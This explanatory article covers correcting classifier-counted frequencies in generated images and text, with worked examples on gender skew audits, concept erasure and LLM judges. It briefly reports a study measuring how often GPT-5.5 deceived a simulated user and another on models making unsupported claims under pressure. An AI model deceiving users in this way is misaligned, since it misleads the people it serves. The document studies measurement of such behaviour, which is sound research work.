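# Estimating how often an attribute appears in AI-generated outputs when the classifier that counts it makes mistakes

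## Counting an attribute in generated outputs

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Researchers and companies often want to know how frequently an attribute appears in a model's pictures. For example, they may want to know what share of the doctors it depicts look like women, or how many of its images still contain nudity after engineers have tried to remove nudity from the model. Checking every image by eye is slow, so evaluators usually run a classifier, a program that assigns each image to a category, and report the share it flags. Evaluators do the same for text, using a language model as the classifier. But classifiers make mistakes, and the images they wrongly flag may not balance the ones they miss. The reported share can therefore be off by several percentage points even if the classifier is right about nearly every image.

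In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used prompts naming 20 occupations to generate 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models. DeepFace, a face-analysis tool, labelled 76.4% of the images as men. Other audits are larger. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), for example, covers 51,300 images and 27 systems, including FLUX.2, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro.

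### From a prompt to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe how they work. Generation starts from an array of random numbers, and a neural network removes noise from it step by step until a picture remains. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the program combines the two predictions:

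noise to remove = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number w is the guidance scale, which the user can set. A higher value ties the picture more closely to the prompt and tends to reduce variety. Newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use a variant called flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image (*FlowErase-RL*, 2026). The difference hardly matters for counting, because both methods start from random noise. One prompt can therefore yield an unlimited number of different pictures, and evaluators collect a sample by varying the seed, the number that fixes the initial noise.

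In some recent systems, a language model first interprets and expands the user's prompt, following a built-in instruction called the system prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, compared eight models and found a stronger demographic skew in those with this stage than in those without it. When they removed the system prompt, the internal representation of neutral prompts became less strongly associated with gender.

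None of these steps produces a label. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" leaves gender open, the network determines it during denoising, and the output is a grid of pixels. Writing the attribute into the prompt would not help, since the aim is to learn what the model does when nobody specifies it. A classifier therefore has to label the images. *BAFIS* (2026) follows a common arrangement in which one program finds faces and another, FairFace, assigns each face a gender and an ethnicity. An alternative is CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption and can compare a picture with "a man" and "a woman" without extra training. In either case the attribute is how the person looks, since a generated person has no gender identity.

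### What the share is a share of

The expression "the share of women in this model's images" has no definite value until someone says which images. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, propose a template for such tasks: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For a generative model, the population is whatever the prompts and the sampling procedure would produce if one could go on sampling forever. Write c for a prompt and s for the procedure, which includes the model version, the number of denoising steps, the guidance scale and any system prompt. The quantity to estimate is then

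π(c, s) = probability that an image generated from c under s really has the attribute.

The true frequency, or prevalence, of an attribute across a set of prompts is the weighted average of each prompt's probability of producing an output with that attribute. The evaluator chooses the weights.

The share of outputs with an attribute can depend heavily on the prompt. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that mean practically the same thing, each starting with "A photo with the face of", and had the images labelled by hand. The share of women was 18.6% for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". Because people labelled the images, classifier error can't explain this 36-point spread. Each prompt defines a different quantity, so a report that gives one of these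 shares without its prompt is incomplete.

The guidance scale has a similar effect. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings. On FLUX.2, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across these settings averaged 15.9 points. CLIP assigned the labels, so part of this gap could come from changes in its errors as the images change.

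The weights are easier to overlook. Gupta and Brown chose ten historically male-dominated occupations and ten historically female-dominated ones. Images for the second group were 57.6% male, which implies about 95% for the first. With fifteen male-dominated occupations and five female-dominated ones, and the same group averages, the overall figure would have been about 86% instead of 76.4%. Each figure is correct for its own mix of occupations.

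Whether a new prompt list changes the quantity being estimated depends on what the list is for. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measurement with prompt panels, distinguishes two cases. If the evaluator has defined an outside population beforehand, such as everything users typed in a given month, the list is a sample, and a different list gives another estimate of the same quantity. If the list itself defines the population, changing its weights changes the quantity. Most audits by occupation seem to be of the second type. The result can mislead readers who apply it to a different population. Chouldechova and colleagues warn, for example, that sampling adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad behaviour, will vastly overestimate how common that behaviour is in ordinary use.

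A measured frequency can change because the outputs changed or because the classifier did, and *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) shows both. It measured how often the language model GPT-5.5 stayed free of deception in conversations with a simulated user, using another language model as the judge. The rate was 82%, and reruns of the same set-up gave between 82% and 87%. With a different simulated user, it rose above 90%. New conversations form a new population, so the true frequency may have changed. The researchers also swapped the judge while keeping the conversations identical, and the rate ranged from 80% to 95%, a difference due only to the measurement.

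### True and apparent frequency

The share of outputs that the classifier flags is the apparent frequency. Reporting it as the true frequency is called classify and count. An invented example shows how the two frequencies can differ. Suppose a model generates 1,000 images for "a photo of a surgeon", and human raters and a classifier each decide whether the person looks like a woman.

| | Classifier flags "woman" | Classifier does not flag | Total |
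|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see a woman | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Raters do not see a woman | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

A table like this, which compares the classifier's decisions with the true labels, is called a confusion matrix. The reference label is the one the evaluator treats as true, which here is the raters' judgement. The true frequency is 200 in 1,000, or 20%, and the apparent frequency is 22%.

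Sensitivity is the chance that the classifier flags an image that has the attribute, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the chance that it does not flag an image without the attribute, here 760 out of 800, or 95%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0.85 here and would be zero for a classifier no better than chance. The classifier has a lower error rate on images without women, but it makes twice as many mistakes on them (40 against 20) because there are four times as many of them.

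Accuracy, the figure that papers quote most often, combines the two rows. It is 94% in the example, but readers can't tell from that number alone whether the count is too high or too low. Gupta and Brown's check on DeepFace has this limitation. One of them reviewed 50 images by eye and agreed with the tool on 48, but they don't report whether the two disagreements were women labelled as men or the reverse. With so few images, the true rate of agreement could also be anywhere from about 86% to above 99%.

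In a real audit, evaluators can see only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the rest, they need to estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set of items with reference labels. Teo and colleagues tested CLIP on real celebrity portraits and found that it recognised 99.8% of the women and 97.5% of the men. If the attribute is "looks like a woman", these figures are CLIP's sensitivity and specificity, respectively. Applying them to generated faces assumes that CLIP makes mistakes at the same rates on generated faces as on real ones.

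Calibration sets can also consist of generated images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) obtained 1,832 labelled face crops without human raters, by generating groups from prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and treating the demographic in the prompt as the correct label. However, when the generator fails to follow the prompt, a classifier that labels the face correctly is marked wrong. Faces generated from prompts that specify a demographic may also be easier to classify than faces generated from prompts that don't.

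*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as the average score that a classifier gives to images generated from a fixed prompt and guidance scale. Its intervals, computed from 1,000 samples per setting, extend about five points either way. A larger sample would narrow the intervals around that average, but the average would still include the classifier's errors.

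### One half and nearly zero

Evaluators compare the estimated frequency with a target. Two targets are especially common, and the first comes from fairness research. Teo and colleagues describe equal representation as the more widely used definition of fairness. Under this definition, a generator is fair with respect to gender if it produces men and women with equal probability, so the target is 50%. With more than two groups, the target is a uniform distribution. *EmergencyBias* (2026) applied this standard to pictures of emergencies from seven leading generators, and all seven deviated from it.

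*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares the racial shares in generated images with public population data rather than an even split, to avoid building an implicit idea of fairness into the measurement. Gupta and Brown report both comparisons. Women make up 48% of scientists in US labour statistics and between 1% and 18% of the scientists in their images, so the choice of target makes little difference for that occupation. It would make a large difference for nurses, 87% of whom are women. With either target, the frequency in the generated images still has to be estimated, and the classifier's errors affect that estimate equally.

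The other target is close to zero. It is used in concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, which edits or steers a generative model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a type of object. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods into those that retrain part of the model, those that compute new weights directly from a formula, and those that intervene during image generation. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, is a retraining method. It keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains a second copy to predict, when given the concept's name, what the frozen copy would predict with the sign of the guidance term reversed. Prompting the trained copy with the concept's name then pushes the image away from the concept.

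To test whether a concept has been erased, researchers generate images from prompts that used to produce it and run a detector on them. Tests for nudity usually use a benchmark of 4,703 prompts. Gandikota and colleagues reported that a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0, whose makers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. For objects, *HyperErase* (2026) uses an ordinary image classifier, while *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture contains the erased character or brand. Some papers instead report the total number of exposed body parts, which is not a share of outputs because one image can contain several.

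The rates in this field can be very low. *FlowErase-RL* reports that its method left the erased object detectable in 0.77% of cases, compared with 54.78% for ESD on the same base model. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean images would give a rate of about 1%, higher than 0.77%, even for a model that had lost the concept completely.

### Right labels and right shares

A classifier that labels more items correctly does not necessarily give a better estimate of a share. Suppose the classifier used on the 1,000 surgeons were replaced with a worse one, whose sensitivity is 80% and whose specificity is still 95%. It would flag 160 of the 200 women and 40 of the 800 men. That is 80 mistakes instead of 60, but the count would be exactly 200 because the 40 women it misses are offset by the 40 men it wrongly flags. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives a similar case but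 still calls counting flags systemically flawed, since the errors cancel only under particular test conditions. If another prompt produced 100 women in 1,000 images, the same classifier would flag 125.

A classifier can also overcount. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) describes one that correctly classifies 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of those without. In a city where 1,000 of 10,000 houses have panels, it counts 1,250.

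Mistakes on single images matter to someone who wants to filter them individually, but an auditor who wants a percentage can tolerate many mistakes, provided their net effect is known. Some researchers even prefer methods that are poor at guessing any one person's demographic group, because this protects privacy. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) show in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* that such a method can still estimate differences between groups precisely.

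Epidemiologists and machine learning researchers separately developed methods for estimating how common something is when the classifier makes mistakes. Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. In machine learning, the problem is called quantification, and *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) traces it to a 2005 paper by Forman. A quantifier estimates the share of each class in a collection and need not label individual items. One of the simplest quantifiers, adjusted classify and count, uses the same formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

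## How classifier errors bias a counted frequency

The outputs that a classifier flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. Let p be the true frequency of the attribute and q the apparent frequency. A share p of the outputs has the attribute, and the classifier flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. The remaining 1 − p lack it, and the classifier flags a fraction of these equal to 1 − specificity, its false-positive rate. Adding the two parts gives

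q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

For the surgeon images, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22, which matches the 22% in the table. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the same expression from the law of total probability and then collects the terms that contain p:

q = (1 − specificity) + J × p.

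The apparent frequency rises in a straight line with the true frequency, with a slope equal to Youden's J. It equals the false-positive rate when no output has the attribute and the sensitivity when every output has it. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) points out that the apparent frequency must lie between those two values, apart from chance variation in the sample. If J is zero, the apparent frequency is the same whatever the model produces, apart from that variation.

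The surgeon classifier would give these counts at different true frequencies:

| True frequency | Apparent frequency | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | +5 |
| 1% | 5.85% | +4.85 |
| 20% | 22% | +2 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | −4 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

### The frequency at which errors cancel

Subtracting p from q gives the bias. Haile and Kronthaler (2025), in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity*, write it as

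bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) − (1 − sensitivity) × p.

The left-hand term is the share of all outputs that the classifier wrongly flags, and the right-hand term is the share that it misses. They are equal at exactly one true frequency, the cancellation point:

p* = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

For the surgeon classifier, the cancellation point is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a language-model judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its cancellation point is 75%, so the judge overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any model that is right more often.

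The line can also be written in terms of the cancellation point:

q = J × p + (1 − J) × p*.

For any classifier that is better than chance but imperfect, the apparent frequency is therefore a weighted average of the true frequency and the cancellation point, p*. For the surgeon classifier, the weights are 85% on the true frequency and 15% on a p* of one third, so every count moves towards one third. The worse classifier, with 80% sensitivity, counted exactly 200 women among 1,000 surgeons because its p* is 20%, which happened to be the true frequency.

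The bias changed sign during a study of Swiss schoolchildren. Researchers tested the children for COVID-19 antibodies in five rounds between June 2020 and June 2022, using the same test throughout, with 94% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. The share testing positive rose from 4.0% to 94.5%. Haile and Kronthaler estimate that the raw share was about 0.5 points too high in the first round and 5.6 points too low in the last. With this test, false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true frequency is about 12%, and the epidemic pushed the true frequency from below that level to above it.

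Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, calls it ill-conceived to try to avoid this bias by adjusting the classifier's threshold, the score above which it flags an item, until false alarms and misses balance. A new threshold changes sensitivity and specificity, and so changes the frequency at which the two errors cancel, but an evaluator would need to know the true frequency already to choose the right threshold. Forman trained a text classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Its F-measure, a score that combines the share of positives found with the share of flags that are correct, reached nearly 90%, but its counts were wrong when the test items were not split evenly between positives and negatives.

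The bias is sometimes too small to matter. Haile and Kronthaler reviewed 314 COVID-19 antibody studies and found that 77% made no correction for test errors. Among the 122 uncorrected studies that reported both sensitivity and specificity, 60% had an expected bias of less than one point. In the rest, the expected bias was as large as 12.2 points downward and 7.1 points upward. But many antibody tests have a specificity above 99%, which few image classifiers are likely to match. With the surgeon classifier, the bias stays within two points only if the true frequency is between 20% and about 47%.

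### Larger samples

Generating more outputs doesn't reduce the bias. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* notes that an evaluator with an imperfect test computes the standard error from the apparent share, q. The usual formula is the square root of q(1 − q)/n, where n is the number of outputs. This error shrinks as n grows, however far q is from the true share, p.

Suppose the true frequency is 60% and the surgeon classifier's count comes out at its expected 56%. With 100 images, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 66%, which includes the true frequency. With 1,000 images it runs from 53% to 59%, and with 10,000 from 55% to 57%. These narrower intervals exclude the true frequency because adding images reduces sampling error but not the classifier's bias.

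*Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias in generated text. The researchers asked language models to write 10,000 short stories each, requested a positive, neutral or negative tone for every story, and used three classifiers to check whether the stories had the requested tone. For Llama-3.3-70B, the classifiers gave success rates of 61%, 72% and 80%. Each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, so at least two of them must be badly biased. Human raters read 100 of the stories and found that 87 had the requested tone. The interval for this estimate is much wider, roughly 79% to 92%, but the human ratings measure the quantity the researchers wanted.

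### Why accuracy does not determine the bias

A classifier's overall error rate is the share of outputs it wrongly flags plus the share it misses. The bias in the counted frequency is the first share minus the second. The error rate therefore limits the size of the bias but doesn't determine it. A classifier that classifies 94% of outputs correctly can give a frequency anywhere from six percentage points too low to six too high.

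Suppose a classifier makes 60 mistakes on the 1,000 surgeons, 200 of whom are women. If all 60 mistakes are missed women, it counts 140 women. If they are all men wrongly flagged as women, it counts 260. The original classifier made both kinds of mistake and counted 220.

Accuracy also depends on how common the attribute is among the test items, and it can rise while the count gets worse. At a true frequency of 20%, the surgeon classifier is 94% accurate and its count is 22%. At a true frequency of 1%, its accuracy rises to almost 95%, but its count is 5.85%, nearly six times too high. About 85% of the images it flags would be false alarms.

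### Rare attributes and percentage reductions

Low frequencies are the normal case in concept erasure. Suppose that engineers edit a model and that the true frequency of the concept on a set of test prompts falls from 60% to 1%. An evaluator measures it before and after with a detector whose sensitivity is 90% and specificity 95%. Before the edit, the apparent frequency is

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 56%.

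After the edit, it is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.85%.

The true reduction is 59/60, or 98.3%. The evaluator would report 50.15/56, or about 90%.

Most of the remaining 5.85% is false alarms. Even if the edit had removed the concept completely, the detector would still flag 5% of the images, and the reported reduction would be 91%, the highest score any erasure method could get on this test except by chance. False alarms also make the methods look more alike than they are. If one method leaves the concept in 1% of images and another leaves it in 3%, the apparent frequencies are 5.85% and 7.55%, so the second looks only 29% higher than the first when it is actually three times as high.

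*When Bayes goes bad* finds in simulations that specificity controls the error when an attribute is rare, while sensitivity controls it when the attribute is common. In the example, raising the detector's specificity from 95% to 99% would lower the count after the edit from 5.85% to 1.89%. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 100% would instead increase the count slightly to 5.95%, further from the true frequency, because the misses had been offsetting a few of the false alarms.

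With constant error rates, the reported reduction is the true reduction multiplied by

J × p₀ / (1 − specificity + J × p₀),

where p₀ is the true frequency before the edit. This factor is 0.91 when p₀ is 60%, but only 0.63 when p₀ is 10%. An evaluator who tested a perfect erasure method on prompts that rarely produced the concept in the first place would therefore report a 63% reduction. Percentage reductions from test sets with different starting frequencies are not comparable unless the false-positive rate is negligible.

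Ratios behave the same way, because false positives add the same amount to the numerator and the denominator. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example with the same error rates as the detector above. The true event rates in two groups are 10% and 5%, a ratio of 2, but the apparent rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, a ratio of 1.46. If specificity were perfect, each apparent rate would be the true rate times the sensitivity. The sensitivity would then cancel, and the ratio would be correct even if the detector missed half the cases.

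A similar problem arises in vaccine research, where effectiveness is a percentage reduction in infections. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated tests that missed some infections. When specificity was perfect and the test was equally sensitive in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the estimated odds ratio of infection between the two groups was at most about 3% too high. With a specificity of 99%, it was 8% to 38% too high, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

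### Distance from an even split

Many fairness audits report a model's distance from the 50% target. Measured from one half, the line becomes

q − ½ = J × (p − ½) + (sensitivity − specificity) / 2.

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the final term is zero and the apparent imbalance is J times the true one. The audit then understates any imbalance, but a balanced generator still appears balanced.

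If the classifier's two error rates differ, a balanced generator appears skewed. With the surgeon classifier, a generator that produces 50% women appears to produce 47.5%, and one that produces 52.9% appears balanced. Generators with equally strong but opposite skews also get different scores. One that depicts 10% women and one that depicts 90% are both 40 points from balance, but the first appears to be 36.5 points away and the second only 31.5. An auditor who ranked them by this score would wrongly conclude that the second was fairer.

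### Differences between models with the same error rates

Evaluators often care less about a frequency than about which of two models has the higher one. If the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' outputs, the comparison keeps its direction. Write the line for models A and B and subtract:

q_A − q_B = [(1 − specificity) + J × p_A] − [(1 − specificity) + J × p_B] = J × (p_A − p_B).

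The false-positive rate cancels in the difference. For a classifier better than chance, J is between zero and one, so the apparent difference has the same sign as the true difference and is never larger in magnitude. With the surgeon classifier, a true gap of 20 points appears as 17. The same holds for each pair of models, so any number of models keep their ranking, although sampling noise can still change it.

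In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson gave this result for comparisons of disease rates, crediting the formula to earlier work. They thought researchers might take some comfort from it, since the error makes a comparison conservative, but the error also makes real differences harder to detect. For the two erasure methods that leave a concept in 1% and 3% of images, the standard approximation gives a sample size of about 760 images per method for an evaluator with perfect labels to have an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level. With the 90%/95% detector, the evaluator needs about 3,400 per method.

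The measured difference between groups shrinks further if a classifier also decides which group each item belongs to. This happens, for example, when an auditor uses classifiers to label both gender and smiling to test whether a model shows women smiling more often than men. Comparisons between two models avoid the problem because the evaluator knows which model made each image. Gullen and colleagues show that if half the people are in each group, all the error rates are 10%, and errors in the two labels are independent, the apparent difference is 64% of the true one. It would be 80% if only one of the labels had errors.

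### Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking

The guarantee fails if the classifier makes mistakes at different rates on the two models' outputs. The difference then becomes

q_A − q_B = J_B × (p_A − p_B) + (sensitivity_A − sensitivity_B) × p_A + (specificity_B − specificity_A) × (1 − p_A).

The last two terms have nothing to do with which model produces the attribute more often, and together they can outweigh the real difference.

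Suppose erasure method A leaves a concept in 2% of a model's images and method B leaves it in 4%, so A is better. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% on both sets of images. Its specificity is 98% on B's images but 95% on A's, perhaps because A's edits leave odd textures that the detector mistakes for the concept.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 2% | 4% |
| Correct flags | 1.80% | 3.60% |
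| False alarms | 4.90% | 1.92% |
| Apparent frequency | 6.70% | 5.52% |

Method A now looks worse by 1.2 points. With 1,000 images per method, that difference could be due to chance. With 10,000, it is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the evaluator would confidently recommend the wrong method. A specificity gap of 1.8 points would be enough to erase the true two-point difference.

When an attribute is rare, 1 − p_A is close to one, so nearly all of a gap in specificity appears in the comparison, while a gap in sensitivity has little effect. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* reaches a similar conclusion for medical screening, where most of the bias came from false-positive rates, especially the difference between them.

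When the attribute is common, a small difference in sensitivity between two sets of outputs can make a real increase look like a decrease. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a software team that uses a language model to judge whether a product change improved the product's answers. The true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 95% on both the old and new answers, but its sensitivity drops from 90% on the old answers to 87% on the new ones. As a result, the measured share of good answers falls by 0.25 points.

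It is less certain how often error rates differ this much in practice, partly because measuring them separately for each model takes many labels. The best evidence comes from text. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with prompts that put more or less pressure on them. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Against labels from a separate language model, the scorer's F-measure was 0.916 overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These rates rest on only 48 responses per prompt, and a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

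Crayton's check on 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. With the automatic scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge appeared to raise the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, but with the reference labels the increase was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both methods. No human labelled the responses, although labelling with a second language model also gave an increase of 2.3 points.

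*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason error rates can depend on the model being tested. A language model judging answers tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. Comparing a model from the judge's company or family with an unrelated model does not meet the equal-error condition.

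Saaro and colleagues also found a difference between image generators. They asked for pictures with a given number of animals and used the vision-language model LLaVA to check the count. Of the images that human raters considered wrong, LLaVA correctly rejected 30 of 39 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and all 95 from Stable Cascade. Stable Cascade produced the right number in only 5 of 100 images, so its mistakes may have been more obvious.

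In their text results, one classifier ranked two models in the opposite order from human raters. The raters found the requested tone in 87 of 100 stories by Llama-3.3-70B and 80 of 100 by the older and smaller Llama-2-7B. The classifier found it in 61% and 64% respectively of 10,000 stories from each model, a gap too large to be chance. If the classifier had the same error rates on both models, the smaller model would in fact produce the requested tone more often. This is unlikely but possible, since the larger model has an 85% chance of being ahead based on the human labels. The labels also don't reveal a difference in error rates, because the classifier recognised 60 of the larger model's 87 successes and 55 of the smaller model's 80, or 69% in both cases. A difference of a few points in sensitivity would be enough to reverse the order, and 100 labelled stories per model are too few to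 detect it.

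## Correcting a count with known error rates

An evaluator who knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the apparent frequency to the true one. The apparent frequency is q = (1 − specificity) + J × p, so subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by Youden's J gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. The surgeon classifier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, flagged 22% of the images. The correction gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%, which matches the share of women that the raters found. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate removes 1 point too many, because only 4 of the 22 points were false alarms. Dividing by 0.85 restores that point and adds the 2 points of women that the classifier missed.

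The same calculation corrects the rates in the erasure example. The rate before the edit changes from the detector's 56% to 60%, and the rate after it changes from 5.85% to 1%. The estimated reduction therefore rises from about 90% to 98.3%.

### Origins in screening and text classification

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. They also argued that a procedure should be called a "test" only if it detects disease better than chance, meaning its J is above zero.

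Forman arrived at the same formula in 2005 while trying to count news articles on a given subject. His version, the adjusted count, works with numbers of items:

true positives in the collection = (items flagged − false-positive rate × total) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

For the surgeons, the corrected count is (220 − 50) / 0.85 = 200. Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues point out in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring* that researchers in epidemiology and on mechanical sorting devices had derived the formula before Forman. Teo and colleagues later built CLEAM, their correction for image generators, on the same relation between true and apparent frequencies.

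Forman tested the adjusted count on 21 text classification tasks. He estimated each classifier's error rates by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest. In test sets with 20% positives, the average adjusted count approached 20% as he added positive training examples, while the plain count did not converge on 20% however much data he supplied. With only ten positive examples, the adjusted count was also far too low, because ten are too few to train a good classifier or to measure its sensitivity.

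### What the correction assumes

The algebra is exact, so any error in a corrected frequency comes from the numbers put into it. If J is zero, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula would help because the count is then unrelated to the true frequency. J is negative when the classifier labels men as women more often than it labels women as women, but Forman notes that the same equation still gives the right count. A J close to zero causes more trouble in practice, because small errors in the inputs then produce large errors in the result. Sadinle and colleagues describe a rule of Forman's that discards any classifier threshold at which the absolute value of J is below 0.25.

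The error rates must also apply to the outputs being counted. Sadinle and colleagues wanted to track defective product information in Amazon's catalogue without paying for new human audits each time. They proposed auditing a sample once to measure the classifier's error rates, then reusing those rates at later dates. This works if defective products and sound products each still look the way they did at the audit, even if the share of defective products changes. Machine learning researchers call a change in the share alone label shift.

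Sensitivity and specificity stay the same under label shift because each describes the classifier's behaviour within one true class, but the share of flags that are correct changes. For the surgeon classifier, 82% of flags are correct when 20% of the images show women, but only 15% are correct when 1% do. Lee and colleagues simulated label shift by holding the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varying that of the calibration answers between 25% and 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while several alternatives became biased, including the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which combines human labels with classifier counts. But the simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets, so the experiment did not test whether real error rates stay the same across datasets, in particular between real and generated images.

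Finally, the correction assumes that errors depend only on the true class. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of women with long hair and 60% of women with short hair. If 80% of the women in the calibration set have long hair, the measured sensitivity is 88%. If a generator gives long hair to 95% of the women it depicts, the sensitivity on its images is about 93%. The measured sensitivity is therefore wrong for this generator, even though the classifier's accuracy on each hair length is unchanged. Lee and colleagues name response length and style as factors that could have this effect on a language-model judge. They suggest measuring the error rates within each group of items, correcting each group's count, and then combining the results.

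The same issue arises if the evaluator weights some prompts more heavily than others. Sadinle and colleagues wanted to estimate the share of customer attention that went to defective products, so popular products counted for more. They show that the formula also corrects a weighted frequency if the error rates do not vary with the weight. An auditor who weights occupations by employment would need the classifier to have the same error rates on common and rare occupations, or separate error rates for each.

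### More than two classes

With several classes, the evaluator needs a full confusion matrix instead of two error rates. Each column describes one true class and gives the chance of each label. An invented age classifier might have these rates:

| Classifier's label | Truly young | Truly middle-aged | Truly old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 15% | 0% |
| Middle-aged | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Old | 0% | 15% | 80% |

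If a generator's people are 80% young, 10% middle-aged and 10% old, the classifier will report 73.5%, 17% and 9.5%. It overstates the middle-aged share by seven points, mostly because it mislabels a tenth of the large young group. To correct the count, write one equation for each label:

0.735 = 0.90 × young + 0.15 × middle-aged

0.170 = 0.10 × young + 0.70 × middle-aged + 0.20 × old

0.095 = 0.15 × middle-aged + 0.80 × old

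Solving the equations gives 80%, 10% and 10%. In matrix notation, the apparent shares are q = Mp and the true shares are p = M⁻¹q, where M is the confusion matrix. M must have an inverse, which generalizes the condition that J is not zero. M would have no inverse if, for example, the classifier labelled half of all middle-aged people exactly as it labels young people and the other half as it labels old people. A group of middle-aged people would then produce the same counts as an even mixture of young and old people.

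The number of error rates grows quickly with the number of classes, from two rates for two classes to thirty for six. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers with six possible recommendations, from strong reject to strong accept, and a judge that leaned towards the middle of the scale. They estimated the confusion matrix from 200 labelled items and averaged the results of ten runs. The judge counted 312 "weak accept" papers on average when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265.

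Individual runs were much less reliable. For "weak reject", with a true count of 300, the reported standard errors imply that the corrected count typically varied by about 37 papers from run to run, compared with 11 for the raw count. The raw count's bias was only 22 papers, so an evaluator with one data set would usually have got a more accurate count in that category without the correction. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories, or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring grades, so that fewer error rates have to be estimated from the labels.

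### Scores instead of flags

Forman rejected averaging classifier scores to estimate how common a class is, even though averaging keeps the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99, which counting items above a threshold discards. Even if the scores are accurate probabilities on the training data, they depend on how common the class was there, so they stop being accurate when the class becomes rarer or more common.

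The average score can be corrected in the same way as the count, however. It is a mixture of the average among items with the attribute and the average among items without it, so

p = (average score − average score without the attribute) / (average score with it − average score without it).

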